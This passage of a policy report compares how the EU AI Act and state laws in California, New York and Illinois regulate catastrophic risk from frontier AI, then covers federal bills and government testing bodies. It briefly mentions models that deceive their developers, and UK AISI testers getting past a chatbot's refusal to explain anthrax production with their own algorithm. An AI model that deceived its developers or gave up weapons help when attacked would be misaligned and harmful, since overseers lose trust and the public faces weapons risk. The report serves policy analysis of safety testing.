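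A judge assessing the LHC's safety could consider the stability of the theory, the reviewers' incentives and the group's habits. Physicists had changed their main argument about black holes twice in nine years. The 2008 safety group came from CERN's own theory division, and its report relied on Giddings and Mangano's paper. Johnson notes that Mangano was a member of the group and that Giddings already had approval for a visiting position at CERN. One member called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", so a judge might ask whether anyone had a reason to look for bad news.

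In his article on government agencies, Johnson argues that generalist judges may even have an advantage over agency scientists, because the scientists have a stake in the experiment. He wants courts to review an agency's decisions about such experiments without deferring to the agency.

The most serious objection is that a biased person can still be right. Giddings's visit to CERN has no effect on how long white dwarfs survive, and any trained physicist can check his calculation. A change of argument may mean that the assessors had settled on the answer in advance, or that they had learned something, and the 2008 argument was much stronger than the ones it replaced. Critics also have motives, such as publicity. Since most experts in a specialised field know one another, a judge who applied these tests strictly could halt almost any large experiment.

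Johnson's tests also give no probability, so a judge could not use them to apply a risk limit or to balance costs against benefits. They seem better suited to deciding whether to order an independent review before the machine starts. A judge who found close ties and a shifting argument could order one without ruling on whether the machine was dangerous.

### What the law demands of AI developers

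AI laws also focus more on how a developer assesses a risk than on whether the assessment is correct. None of the four main laws on weapons risk sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. These laws cover companies that train very large models, whoever funds the work, whereas the NIH's recombinant DNA rules applied only to federally funded laboratories.

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that every signatory must assess.

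California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in summer 2026, and its requirement for independent audits starts in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws follow the same template.

| Law | Who assesses | Who may check | What the developer publishes | Maximum penalty |
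|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer | The Commission's AI Office and, under the code, usually outside evaluators | Summaries where needed to manage the risk; the full report goes to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Outside evaluators, if the developer chooses to use them | Its safety framework, and a summary of the assessment for each new model | $1 million per violation |
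| New York RAISE Act | The developer | A state oversight office, and outside evaluators if the developer chooses | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor every year | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The largest EU fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

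California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must explain how they set capability thresholds, but the law lets them choose the level of each threshold.

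The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. As with uplift, an answer that anyone can find in a textbook doesn't count. But the exception doesn't apply just because a rival's model gives the same answer. OpenAI made a similar comparison with other open-weight models when it released gpt-oss.

The latest problems at Anthropic show how little SB 53 does about an honest mistake. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic rated a risk "very low" while its filters were off on the contractor platforms. Nothing suggests bad faith, so a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for Anthropic not to know they were off. The company also would not have had to report the gap as a critical safety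 incident. The law's definition covers actual harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but not a safeguard that fails without causing harm.

A developer may also change its thresholds, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The public can therefore see that a company has relaxed a rule just before a release, but the state cannot stop the change.

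The biggest difference between the state laws is the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor, while California and New York only require them to describe how they use outside assessors. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids any financial interest between the developer and the auditor and any payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

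Such an auditor would have had a fair chance of finding the contractor gap, because the report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. But the audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company with a badly chosen threshold could pass. Only biologists with access to the unpublished tests could check a verdict like Anthropic's on CB-2, and the bill does not specifically require their involvement.

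### Federal proposals

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026. Congress has not overridden the state laws either. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order and the administration's later proposals are not statutes, and the privacy group EPIC argues that they cannot displace state law.

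The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House, would require independent audits and incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, and it would find it hard to show that a catastrophe was imminent if the weapon might take someone two years to build. A rival bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is closer to strict precaution because it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

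The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the core of the three state laws. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump could still veto a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

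### Government testers

Government specialists in Britain and the United States already test AI models, but they depend on the companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. UK AISI has about 100 staff, some from the intelligence agencies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in both The Star and News Times, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to an algorithm of their own. The article also reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

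That record is strong evidence against any claim that a model's safeguards stop every attack, because one successful attack refutes it. It is weaker evidence that ordinary criminals could break the safeguards, since they lack the institute's skills and software. If the testers one day fail to break a model, how reassuring that is will depend on how much time and access they had.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to first decide which outcomes matter most, with pandemics at the top, then identify the AI abilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. Working in this order should make CAISI less likely to adopt a test because it is convenient. The guide also warns against tests that are not rigorous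 enough.

In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same package included £120 million more for UK AISI. The lab has a different job from AISI. According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, it will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times adds that the lab will ensure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's description does not list testing AI models among the lab's tasks.

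The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing credits, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on AI companies for up to two-thirds of its resources is a manageable problem for a lab that develops vaccines, but it would be much more serious if the government later asked the lab to judge whether those companies' models are safe.
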